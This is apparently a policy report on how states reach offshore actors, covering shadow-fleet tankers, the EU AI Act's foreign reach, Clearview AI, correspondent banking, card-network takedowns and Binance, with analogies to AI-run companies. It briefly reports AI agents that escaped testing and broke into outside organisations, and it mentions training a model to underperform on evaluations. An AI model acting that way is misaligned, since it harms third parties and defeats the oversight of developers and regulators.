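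Britain estimated in July 2026 that more than 700 such vessels carried three-quarters of Russia's sanctioned oil (Cook 2026, *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker*). By then the EU had sanctioned nearly 700 ships. Western governments also press flag states to remove these ships from their registers, but the owners find new flags quickly. UNCTAD cites research showing that the average time between a ship being sanctioned and changing its flag halved in 2025.

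When no real registry will accept a ship, its owner can use a fake registration. Some fraudsters forge certificates, and others set up fake registries in countries' names without their knowledge. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, listed 529 falsely flagged ships in April 2026 and 587 in November, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Almost 40 countries, including landlocked Kyrgyzstan, have reported misuse of their flags. The Maritime Executive's *Landlocked Central Asian Kyrgyz Republic Warns IMO of False Flag* describes fraudulent operations moving to a new country as fast as governments can issue warnings.

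Other tankers take over the identity of a ship that no longer exists. Every large merchant ship has an IMO number that stays with the hull through changes of name, owner and flag. Using a scrapped ship's number therefore defeats the main method of following a ship from one flag to the next. The Maritime Executive's *Norwegian Shipowners Call on IMO to Address ID Theft of Scrapped Vessels* reports that Norwegian owners are angry that the identities of ships they scrapped have turned up on working tankers.

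In April 2026 the IMO's legal committee adopted its first guidelines on ship registration. CNSS's *Cracking Down on Maritime Fraud and Flag Abuse!* (2026) lists stronger checks on owners and ship identity among them. UNCTAD had described the planned guidelines as non-mandatory. The guidelines may help an honest registry spot a forged document, but a fake registry has no reason to follow them.

### Boarding the tankers

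European governments have turned to boarding tankers at sea. On 14 June 2026 British marines boarded the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel. The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) gives the ship's flag as Cameroon, the last country on the Paris black list. *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026) reports that more than five months later the ship was still anchored off southern England with over 113,000 tonnes of Russian crude on board. Britain had not announced when it would move the ship or who would pay to unload the oil. As of 11 November it had intercepted no other tanker under the same powers.

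Two later boardings ended much sooner. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports that EU forces boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean on 13 November, confirmed that its flag was false, and let it sail on. Ship-tracking sites showed it under the flag of Zimbabwe, which is also landlocked. On 1 December Spanish commandos on an EU mission boarded the *Soufia 1* off Oman, found that it had no nationality, and released it too.

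gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) points out that a warship's right to check a stateless ship's papers doesn't automatically allow it to seize the ship for breaking sanctions. The EU mission said that what it learned could support further sanctions, or action by the authorities at the tanker's destination. Enforcement would then depend on a port again, and on whether the government there wanted to act.

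France has made somewhat more progress with at least one ship. It boarded at least three tankers in 2026 and released one in February after a penalty of several million euros, according to ABC News' *EU naval force boards vessel in the Indian Ocean* (2026).

Sanctions and boardings have made the trade harder without stopping it. Schuler reports a British government estimate that about 200 ships have stopped trading or had to anchor, and that tankers under British sanctions loaded 28% less oil in the following year. Tankers under sanctions still carried 69% of Russia's seaborne crude exports in October 2026. Britain and France planned a conference in Paris on 4 December to consider more boardings. Governments that seize more tankers will need places to hold them, since a single seized tanker can occupy an anchorage for five months.

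### What an agent has in common with a ship

An AI-run company can choose where to register as freely as a shipowner can, and the state that registers it has as little reason to supervise it closely as a flag state has to supervise a ship. Shipping's "genuine link" requirement is a discouraging precedent for requiring an AI-run company to have a real connection with the country that registers it. Such a rule would need to define a real connection and give other countries some way to refuse companies that lack one.

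The Paris lists are a more promising model. A group of states could record how often AI-run companies from each registry failed an inspection, and inspect companies from the worst registries more often. Argentina would then have a reason to care how the companies it registered behaved, because failures by some would bring more inspections for the rest. However, the statistics would require each company or agent to have a lasting identity, and even IMO numbers stamped on steel hulls have been stolen. A registry might also close and reopen under another name before it reached 30 inspections.

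The larger difference is that a ship is a physical object. It is in one place at a time, is visible from the air, and must enter a port to deliver its cargo. An officer who detains it holds the whole asset, which may be worth tens of millions of dollars and earns nothing while detained. An AI agent can serve a customer in Rotterdam from a rented server in another country. If an inspector suspends one copy, others can take over, so the owner may lose almost nothing. An inspector can also see a broken lifeboat from the deck of a ship, but would need access to an agent's code, records or model to learn much about it.

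An agent keeps relying on services it can't supply for itself. The data centre that runs it, the bank or exchange that handles its money, and the platform where it finds customers could each enforce rules on it, as ports do on visiting ships. A state that controls market access could do the same. It is unclear whether any of these would be as hard to avoid as European ports once were for most shipowners. The shadow fleet needed only a few willing buyers to make avoiding those ports worthwhile, and an agent might need only one willing host.

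## Using market access to reach AI firms abroad

European ports could discipline shipowners because the owners wanted to unload there. The European Union tries to influence foreign AI companies similarly, by setting conditions for selling to its roughly 450 million people. A company in Argentina or California that wants European customers has to follow the EU's AI Act no matter where its servers are.

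European regulators have repeatedly fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, without collecting anything. The company has no European business, so the threat of losing customers there has had little effect on it.

### The effects doctrine

Under the effects doctrine, a state can regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. American judges developed the doctrine in competition cases. In 1945 a federal appeals court considered the case of a Canadian company that had joined an aluminium cartel run through a Swiss corporation. The members had made their agreement abroad, but the court held that American law applied if they had meant to affect imports into the United States and had done so.

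Other governments resented this for decades. Britain passed a law in 1980 that let ministers forbid British companies to comply with such foreign orders. The EU gradually moved towards the American position. In 2017 its top court accepted that European competition law could cover an arrangement in which Intel paid the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to delay laptops containing a rival's chips. The test was whether the conduct would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU.

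An agent in Brazil that defrauds pensioners in Lyon would easily meet that test. An agent that sells cheap translations to Brazilians, and so takes some export business from a French agency, probably would not, because the effect on France is indirect. Releasing a dangerous model is harder to classify because harm in Europe may be foreseeable, but someone else has to download and misuse the model first.

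### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act uses more specific tests than the general doctrine. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly to postpone some of its duties, but *Article 2* still covers foreign companies in two main ways. It applies to a provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The Act also applies to providers and professional users outside the EU if their system's output "is used in the Union".

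The second rule goes further than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which covers foreign companies only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that the AI Act states this rule inconsistently. An introductory recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article itself refers to output that is used there. If a company's output is used in the EU but the company never expected that, the Act could therefore cover it under the article's wording but not under the recital's.

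Foreign providers of high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models must also appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before they start selling there, a duty that follows similar requirements in the GDPR and other EU laws (Friedl 2025). The representative keeps the provider's documents available and answers regulators' questions. Authorities can fine the representative of a high-risk provider for neglecting its own duties, so a careful representative will hesitate to act for a client that looks unreliable. But a company that plans to ignore the Act altogether will presumably not appoint a representative.

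### An agent with one European customer

Suppose an Argentine company uses servers in Brazil to run an agent that ranks job applicants, and the agent's only EU customer is an employer in Lyon. That one customer is enough for the company to have put the agent on the EU market, because the Act sets no minimum number. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so once the postponed rules apply, the company will need a representative, technical documentation and a way for humans to oversee the agent. The company would have far fewer duties if the agent only translated text.

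Now suppose the employer hires a consultancy in São Paulo, which uses the agent and sends a shortlist to Lyon. The Argentine company may not know that the employer exists. The article still covers the company because someone in Lyon uses the agent's output, but the recital may not. The recital seems fairer to a company that was honestly unaware, but it would also reward companies for not asking where their output goes.

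Complying may cost more than the customer is worth. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that bringing some systems into line with the Act costs as much as €400,000, or €100,000 a year if spread over four years. If the Lyon contract brings in €50,000 of profit a year, the company is better off dropping the customer or ignoring the Act than complying, even if ignoring the Act is certain to lose it the customer eventually. With 100 similar customers, the company would make €5 million a year in the EU. If compliance still cost the same, and leaving fines aside, ignoring the Act would then be more profitable only if the chance of exclusion was below 2%, by the earlier formula.

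French authorities would have trouble fining a company in Argentina over one contract, but the employer is in Lyon, and the Act applies to it as a professional user of the agent. Because the employer risks a penalty itself, it has a reason to ask for the company's paperwork. Cautious customers may do more than regulators to make a small foreign provider comply.

### Bradford's conditions

Companies sometimes follow EU rules outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect and described five conditions for it in *The Brussels Effect* (2020).

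- The market is large enough that companies don't want to lose it.
- The regulator has the expertise and the legal powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is legal almost everywhere.
- The rules target something that can't easily move. European consumers stay in Europe, for example, while capital can leave.
- Making one version of the product for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate one for Europe. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

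Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied a modified version of these conditions to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively concluded that companies would follow parts of the EU's rules worldwide, and that large American technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to do so. The outcome depended largely on how early in development the European version had to differ. A company can add a notice for European users at the end, but a rule about training data could force it to build a second model.

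Their study assessed a draft of the Act and came out a few months before ChatGPT. The final Act adds separate rules for general-purpose models. Their distinction between early and late changes still helps explain what AI companies have done since.

### Products withheld from Europe

Several companies have launched AI products elsewhere first and brought them to the EU later.

| Product | First launch | EU launch |
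|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | Spring 2025 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |

Most of these delays had more to do with privacy or competition law than with the AI Act. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms, while Google and Meta had to deal with Ireland's privacy regulator. Apple's delay was also partly an ordinary staged release, since it began with American English. All four launches came before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so they are only indirect evidence of the Act's effects.

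These cases support Bradford on the size of the market, because all four companies eventually launched in the EU. But they count against non-divisibility, because a company that knows roughly where its users are can easily switch a feature off for Europeans and sell the original version to everyone else. Meta did something similar with downloadable models. Its licences for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 and for Llama 4 withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU, although a licence can't physically stop a download.

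Italy offers a slightly better example of the Brussels effect. Its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In the week before service resumed, the company let users worldwide turn off their chat history, though it may have planned this anyway.

The effect should be strongest for duties that apply to the model itself. A company that has to assess whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack will normally do so once, and the result is the same in Paris and Chicago. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, so not all of this work is a result of EU rules.

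### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. Because it applies to worldwide turnover, a company can't reduce the maximum by booking its European sales in a haven.

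OpenAI and Anthropic are the first companies to face questions under these powers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

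The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. By 6 December it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisation based in the EU, which would strengthen its claim to regulate tests that companies ran elsewhere. If the exemption covers such tests, the EU could regulate models sold in its market but would have little power over agents that escape before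 their models go on sale.

Both companies have a large European business to protect, and both replied to the requests. The inquiries therefore test what the Act covers, but they won't show whether the EU can make an unwilling company obey.

### Clearview AI

Clearview is a much harder case because it has been unwilling to comply from the start. The New York company collects photos of faces from websites and social media and sells searches of them, mainly to police and other government agencies. It claims to have more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. Many show Europeans who never consented, and regulators in several countries found that the company was breaking the GDPR.

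Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in April 2023 because the company had sent no proof that it was complying, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*. The Dutch regulator imposed a €30.5 million fine and four enforcement orders in May 2024, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The fines total €95.7 million.

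Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (April 2025) found that Clearview had not paid a single euro in fines. In October 2025, noyb still described the company as ignoring the authorities, and no payment has been reported since.

Regulators struggled even to deliver their notices to Clearview. The company had never appointed the European representative that the GDPR requires, so Greece sent its notice through the consulate in New York, but nobody from the company collected it. Italy also tried its consulate and then asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help. An Italian official hoped that an American judge could order Clearview to cooperate once the company had formally received the notice, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

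Foreign fines seem hard to collect from AI firms in the United States. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. According to a 2021 study for the EU's data protection board, GDPR fines might be unenforceable abroad without a treaty, and the EU has no such treaty with the United States.

European pressure did have some effect on Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using the service, and the Dutch regulator has warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties too. Clearview now says it has no customers in the EU. So regulators have kept the company out of the European market, but photos of Europeans are still in its database, where foreign police can search them. Market exclusion can protect Europeans from using a bad product, but it doesn't protect those whose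 photos the company uses to provide its service elsewhere.

The case also reveals a gap in Bradford's conditions, because a firm with a non-divisible product can stay out of a market instead of changing the product worldwide. Clearview's former chief executive said that a photo doesn't show whether someone is French, so the company couldn't delete only French people's photos. Selling in Europe might therefore require Clearview to change its database for the whole world. It stays out because it earns its money from American government agencies.

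American law has cost Clearview more than European law has. In March 2025, a judge approved the company's settlement of a class action based largely on an Illinois biometric privacy law. The settlement gave the people in Clearview's database a 23% stake in the company, and the parties valued that stake at about $52 million. The plaintiffs could sue in a court that had power over Clearview's assets, which no European regulator could do.

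### What later rulings changed

Britain is the only country in Europe where Clearview has fought the case in court. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power to do so, because Clearview was serving foreign police and governments.

The Upper Tribunal, a higher court, reversed this decision in October 2025. Its summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), gives three findings that could matter for AI agents.

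- Collecting and sorting data automatically for possible later use can count as monitoring people's behaviour. No human has to be watching.
- The law also covers a company whose work relates to monitoring that its customers carry out.
- A private company doesn't escape the law because its customers are foreign governments.

An agent that builds profiles of British residents from a server in Brazil could therefore be subject to British privacy law, even if no person looks at the profiles and the agent has no customers in Britain. But a new appeal could overturn these findings. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and news outlets had reported no judgment by early December. Clearview argues that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).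 It also argues that the law shouldn't apply to services for foreign states. Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the ICO, replies that the appeal fails if Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, whatever its customers do (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

If the ICO wins, the case goes back to the first tribunal, which still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law. The ICO could try to collect its £7.5 million fine only after that decision, and it would then have the same problem as Greece.

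Regulators and campaigners have also targeted the people who run Clearview. The Dutch regulator has looked into holding the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria, where some privacy violations are crimes. If prosecutors take up the complaint and win, the managers could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. That threat might worry managers with family or business there, but it would be useless against a company without human managers.

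### Intermediaries and virtual private networks

Customers can also get around exclusion by using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server in another country, so a person in Milan may appear to be in New York. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while data on web searches and network traffic showed a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing blocks.

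A company that blocks European IP addresses can argue that it never put its product on the EU market and didn't intend Europeans to use the output. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI privately, so when someone in Milan uses a VPN to reach a foreign agent for personal reasons, the Italian authorities may have nobody to penalise. A business that reaches the agent through a VPN is still a professional user under the Act, and its payments and correspondence leave a record that an investigator could find.

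Regulators can deal more easily with resellers based in Europe, because the Act gives importers and distributors duties of their own. The consultancy in São Paulo is more useful for avoiding the Act, because it puts a second company between the agent and Lyon, in a country where European regulators have no more power than in Argentina.

### The loopholes in *Red Teaming AI Policy*

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian list ways to reduce or escape duties under the AI Act while complying with its wording. A company can use several of them without leaving Europe.

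| Method | What the company does | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human wrapper | Staff outside the EU read the AI's output and send Europe their own decision | Staff cost money, and may only pass on what the AI recommends |
| Software wrapper | A simple program abroad combines several AI results into one | The final result still comes from AI |
| Research label | The company treats commercial work as research | The exemption doesn't cover the product once it is on the market |
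| Open-source label | It publishes a model that others can't afford to run | Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption |
| General-purpose label | It sells a teaching tool as a model that happens to be good at teaching | Its advertising may show the real purpose |
| Smaller training run | It copies a large model's abilities into one below the compute threshold | The Commission can use other criteria |

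The threshold in the last row is 10²⁵ calculations during training. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold carries systemic risk and adds further duties. A developer could also choose tests that make a model look weak, or train it to do badly on them.

Companies can also shift duties onto one another. The provider carries most of them, so it may define its system's purpose narrowly and leave the customer responsible for other uses. A customer that retrains a system may become its provider, but one that gets the same result by rewriting the instructions may not. This gap could become important because much of the work of setting up an agent is writing instructions and connecting it to tools.

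The study presents these mostly as predictions. It found little documented use of them under the Act and warns that courts may reject some. The Act's recitals state that it covers foreign output partly to prevent circumvention, which would help a regulator against a company that set up a wrapper only to avoid the Act. Moving servers may not help companies much either. Google once argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply because its processing took place on remote servers, but a court let the case continue because Illinois residents had taken the photos and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

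The human wrapper is particularly impractical for agents. It might work for a consultancy that produces ten shortlists a month, but a firm whose agent answers 50,000 customer questions a day would need hundreds of people to read the output, and their wages would probably cost more than complying with the Act.

### Which agents need a large market

Developers of the most capable models depend heavily on large markets because they have to recover the cost of training from many customers. Agents that sell to European companies also depend on Europe, even if they are small. Their customers want contracts and invoices, and many will refuse a supplier that could get them fined. Both groups will usually either comply with a market's rules or stay out of that market, whichever costs less. A country with a much smaller market than the EU should expect more of them to stay out.

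Exclusion from the European market is no threat to an agent that trades cryptocurrency for its owner, or to one that searches photos for a foreign police force. It is also no threat to an agent that defrauds Europeans, since its victims never had permission to deal with it. Exclusion probably wouldn't threaten Qu and colleagues' self-funding agents either, since they can look for income outside Europe.

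The EU may still be able to reach some of these agents through their suppliers. An agent with no European customers may run on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and those companies have European customers to lose. The Commission already asks developers how they monitor the use of their models. It could go further and press them to cut off any agent that harms Europeans, wherever its owner lives. The owner could avoid this by switching to an open-weight model, if one is good enough.

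## Using banks and payment networks to reach AI firms abroad

An AI company that switches to an open-weight model no longer depends on OpenAI or Anthropic, but it still has to collect money from its customers. Dollar payments made through a bank normally pass through New York, even if neither the customer nor the company is American. This gives the United States influence over companies that sell nothing there. Other governments have much less of this influence because world trade relies less on their currencies. In April 2025 the dollar was on one side of 89% of foreign exchange trades, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

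### Following a dollar payment

Suppose a firm in Lyon pays $10,000 to an AI-run company that has an account at a bank in Mauritius. Neither the firm's bank nor the company's has direct access to the American payment system, so each uses a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for foreign banks so they can make payments in its currency.

| Step | Where | Can the US stop it directly? |
|---|---|---|
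| 1. The firm's bank takes $10,000 from its account and sends payment instructions | France | No |
| 2. The French bank's correspondent deducts $10,000 from that bank's account | New York | Yes |
| 3. This correspondent pays the Mauritian bank's correspondent through an American clearing system | New York | Yes |
| 4. The second correspondent adds $10,000 to the Mauritian bank's account | New York | Yes |
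| 5. The Mauritian bank credits the company | Mauritius | No |

Banks usually send the instructions over SWIFT, a messaging network that doesn't move money itself. The American banks compare the names in the message with the government's sanctions lists and must freeze or reject a payment that matches.

A company that isn't on a list can easily pass this check, and an agent whose company is listed could register another under a new name. The American banks have no relationship with the company and see only the information in the message. Only the bank in Mauritius can find out who controls the company, so the United States has developed several ways to pressure foreign banks.

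### Fines on foreign banks

The French bank BNP Paribas spent years hiding its customers' names from American banks. Between 2004 and 2012 it moved more than $8.8 billion through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under American sanctions, according to the Justice Department's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. In 2006, after some Cuban payments failed, the bank removed the references to Cuba and sent the money again as a lump sum. For its Sudanese clients it used "satellite banks". A compliance officer had identified nine Arab banks whose accounts at BNP Paribas existed only to clear dollars for banks in Sudan.

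In 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $8.97 billion, slightly more than the value of the transactions at issue. It also had to part with 13 employees, including its chief operating officer, and stop clearing dollars for a year in the business lines most involved. The governor of France's central bank said the transactions had broken no French or European rules. The United States could still punish the bank because the dollars had passed through New York, where BNP Paribas also had a branch and a great deal of business to lose.

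A large bank that wants to avoid a similar penalty will ask more questions about an AI-run company before giving it an account. But the case also shows that a bank can violate sanctions for a long time before it is punished. BNP Paribas removed names from payment messages for years, and continued some of its Iranian business for almost two years after promising to cooperate with investigators.

### Exclusion from correspondent accounts

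A small foreign bank may have no American branch to fine, but it probably has a correspondent bank. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) name a foreign bank as a "primary money laundering concern" and bar American banks from holding accounts for it. The ban also extends to foreign banks that give the excluded bank an indirect link to the United States (National Law Review, *FinCEN Imposes Section 311 Fifth Special Measure on Latvian Bank ABLV*, 2018), so the excluded bank can't simply send its payments through another foreign bank.

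FinCEN used this power against ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, on 13 February 2018. ABLV's customers were mostly foreign shell companies with hidden owners, according to the law firm Post & Schell, and FinCEN alleged that the bank had handled transactions connected with North Korea's missile programme. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2018) gave the public until 17 April to comment, but depositors withdrew about €600 million within days, other banks stopped dealing with ABLV, and its shareholders voted to close it on 26 February. The proposal also named ABLV's subsidiary in Luxembourg, according to an assessment by the ECB, the euro area's central bank.

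FinCEN eventually withdrew both the finding and the proposed ban. An American agency had brought down a European bank in 13 days with a proposal that never became a rule. That speed would be useful against AI agents, which can move much faster than courts. But no court had examined the allegations before the bank collapsed. Latvian prosecutors later charged eight people with laundering €2.1 billion, according to Latvia's Ministry of Finance, so FinCEN's suspicions probably had some basis.

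Within months, Latvia's parliament also passed a law barring banks from serving a broad class of shell companies. Many of the AI-run companies described in earlier sections would have trouble opening an account under a rule like this, since they have no premises or staff to show that they do real business.

### Withholding on banks that do not report

Congress created the separate American system for reporting offshore accounts in 2010, when it passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). A foreign bank that refuses to report its American customers loses 30% of certain payments from the United States, such as interest and dividends. Bank secrecy laws prevented many banks from complying, so more than 100 governments have signed agreements with the United States that allow the reports.

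Suppose a Swiss bank owns $1 billion of American bonds that pay 4% interest. Refusing to report its American customers would cost it $12 million in tax on its $40 million of yearly interest. If its undeclared American customers bring in $2 million a year in fees, it will either report them or ask them to leave. The American government can impose the tax without proving that any customer has evaded tax, so it needs much less evidence than it did against BNP Paribas.

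Banks complied even though enforcement was weak. A Treasury watchdog found in 2018 that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and done little to enforce it. Lisa De Simone, Rebecca Lester and Kevin Markle (2020) estimated that investment from tax havens in American shares fell by roughly $8 billion to $15 billion after the law. They took this as a sign that fewer Americans were investing at home through hidden foreign accounts. The drop is small compared with the trillions held offshore, but the estimate covers only one way of hiding money.

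A government could extend FATCA's approach to AI by taxing payments to foreign banks that don't identify the people behind AI-run companies. However, FATCA covers American taxpayers, whom a bank can recognise from a passport or place of birth. An AI-run company's registration documents may look the same as any other company's, so a bank would need another way to recognise it.

### Closing sellers' card accounts

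Online shops take many of their payments by card, so two more private companies can refuse to serve a seller: the seller's bank, which accepts the payment, and a network such as Visa, which connects it to the bank that issued the buyer's card. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that the networks' contracts forbid sellers to supply goods that are illegal in the buyer's country, and that the seller's bank faces escalating fines if it ignores complaints. A seller in a haven therefore has to follow the law of the buyer's country to keep its card account, even if no court there could reach the seller.

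The best evidence on how well this works comes from two studies of companies that advertised counterfeit goods through spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that had the fewest replacements. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites and identified the sales organisations behind them. They then tried to buy drugs, software and imitation luxury goods, using a different prepaid Visa card for each order. Of 120 attempts, 76 were authorised, and the card issuer's records showed which bank had handled the payment for the seller.

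Only 13 banks handled the payments, and three of them served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The 95% figure is weighted by how much spam advertised each seller, so it isn't a share of sales. It also depends on the assumption that all sites run by the same organisation used the same bank, which the test purchases mostly supported.

Sellers had many fewer alternatives for banks than for everything else. They could replace a web address for about a dollar and rent a server for as little as $30 a month from a host that tolerated complaints. Opening a new account to accept card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly take the sellers as customers. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers could refuse certain payments to the banks involved. This would not require help from Azerbaijan or Latvia, where two of the main banks were.

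In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied the effect of action against the accounts. They followed 25 organisations selling drugs and 15 selling software for about two years, and made 676 attempts to buy, of which 429 succeeded. During this time, owners of the counterfeited brands began making their own test purchases and complaining to the card networks. The researchers obtained data on about 170 complaints, including which accounts they concerned and when the networks received them.

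Most of the accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. After an account closed, the researchers tried again to buy from the same organisation, and compared the results for closed accounts that had received a complaint with the results for those that had not.

| Next attempt to buy | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
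| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

The complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. This is expensive because banks hold back some of a risky seller's revenue, often 10% of sales for three to six months, in case buyers demand refunds. A seller that loses its account can also lose this money, sometimes more than $1 million.

The complaints put more of the software sellers out of business. Of their accounts with complaints, 38% had no later successful purchases, compared with 18% of those without. For drug sellers the figures were 13% and 18%, so there is no sign that complaints made them more likely to stop. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because one large manufacturer pursued every seller and every new account. Several organisations closed, and one participant in a Russian-language forum wrote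 that "the sun is setting" on the trade. The complaint group included only 16 software accounts, but the forum posts support the result.

Sellers found several ways to resist:

- Some telephoned new buyers or demanded identity documents, to keep out investigators. One advertiser working for a drug seller reported that only about 10% of orders then went through.
- Two software sellers stopped offering the products of the manufacturer that was complaining and kept selling other brands' software.
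- Drug sellers disguised their payments as groceries or cosmetics. Almost half of drug payments carried a false label in the last eight months of the study, compared with little more than 10% when it began in 2010.
- One seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

By 2016, payment companies serving these sellers had built systems to filter out test purchases and were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators, according to McCoy (2016). This also makes the earlier table harder to interpret, because a failed purchase could mean the seller had recognised the researchers.

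Few sellers managed to move their customers to other forms of payment, and some software sellers tried Bitcoin without success. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found a similar result in the leaked customer database of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. The service switched to Bitcoin after losing access to PayPal, but customers who had paid through regulated payment services were unlikely to follow.

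An AI-run company that sells to the public would probably face the same difficulty. An investigator could buy something from it for a few dollars and find out which bank handled the payment, as the researchers did. The company's agents might recognise investigators better than human sellers do, but the company would still lose sales by turning away customers it suspected.

### Binance

Binance is the closest example so far of a large financial firm that tried to have no home jurisdiction. Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian, founded the cryptocurrency exchange in 2017 and spent years moving between countries in search of a legal framework that suited him, according to FintecDaily's *探访加密货币大佬赵长鹏* (2026). He said its headquarters was wherever he happened to be. Shearman's *CFTC Charges Digital Asset Exchange And Its Founder* quotes an American regulator's complaint in which the company says it used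 entities in many places to "keep countries clean" and avoided "landing .com anywhere".

The strategy had a weakness because Americans were Binance's largest group of customers. In 2019, Binance said it would block them and opened a separate American exchange. But its executives, including Zhao, planned to help the most valuable American customers open new accounts in the names of offshore companies, according to the Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022. It also matched buyers and sellers automatically, which led to $898 million in trades between Americans and people in Iran.

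Banks grew reluctant to serve Binance before the government brought charges. Fortune (2023) reported that Signature, an American bank, would stop handling transfers under $100,000 for Binance's customers, and that Binance suspended dollar bank transfers that February. Binance said this affected only 0.01% of its monthly users, so losing these transfers can't explain why it settled. The larger threat was probably that other banks and card companies would drop it too. An exchange needs some of them somewhere to bring in customers' money, and many have dollar business to protect.

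Zhao also faced legal risk himself, although he lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. If he had stayed there, he would have risked arrest whenever he travelled, and his company would have gone to trial. On 21 November 2023 he pleaded guilty in Seattle and stepped down as chief executive (Schwartz, 2023). Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept an independent monitor for three years. American Banker's *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines* describes a deal designed to keep the company running. Zhao served four months in prison and kept his shares.

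President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. By then Binance had business ties to World Liberty Financial, a crypto firm that Trump and his sons founded, and FintecDaily reports that many critics called the pardon an exchange of favours. The White House has said Trump's pardons correct unfair prosecutions. *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes that came with hundreds of millions* (Auston-Babcock and Shannon, 2026) reports that more than half of the 88 individual pardons in Trump's first year back in office were for white-collar crimes.

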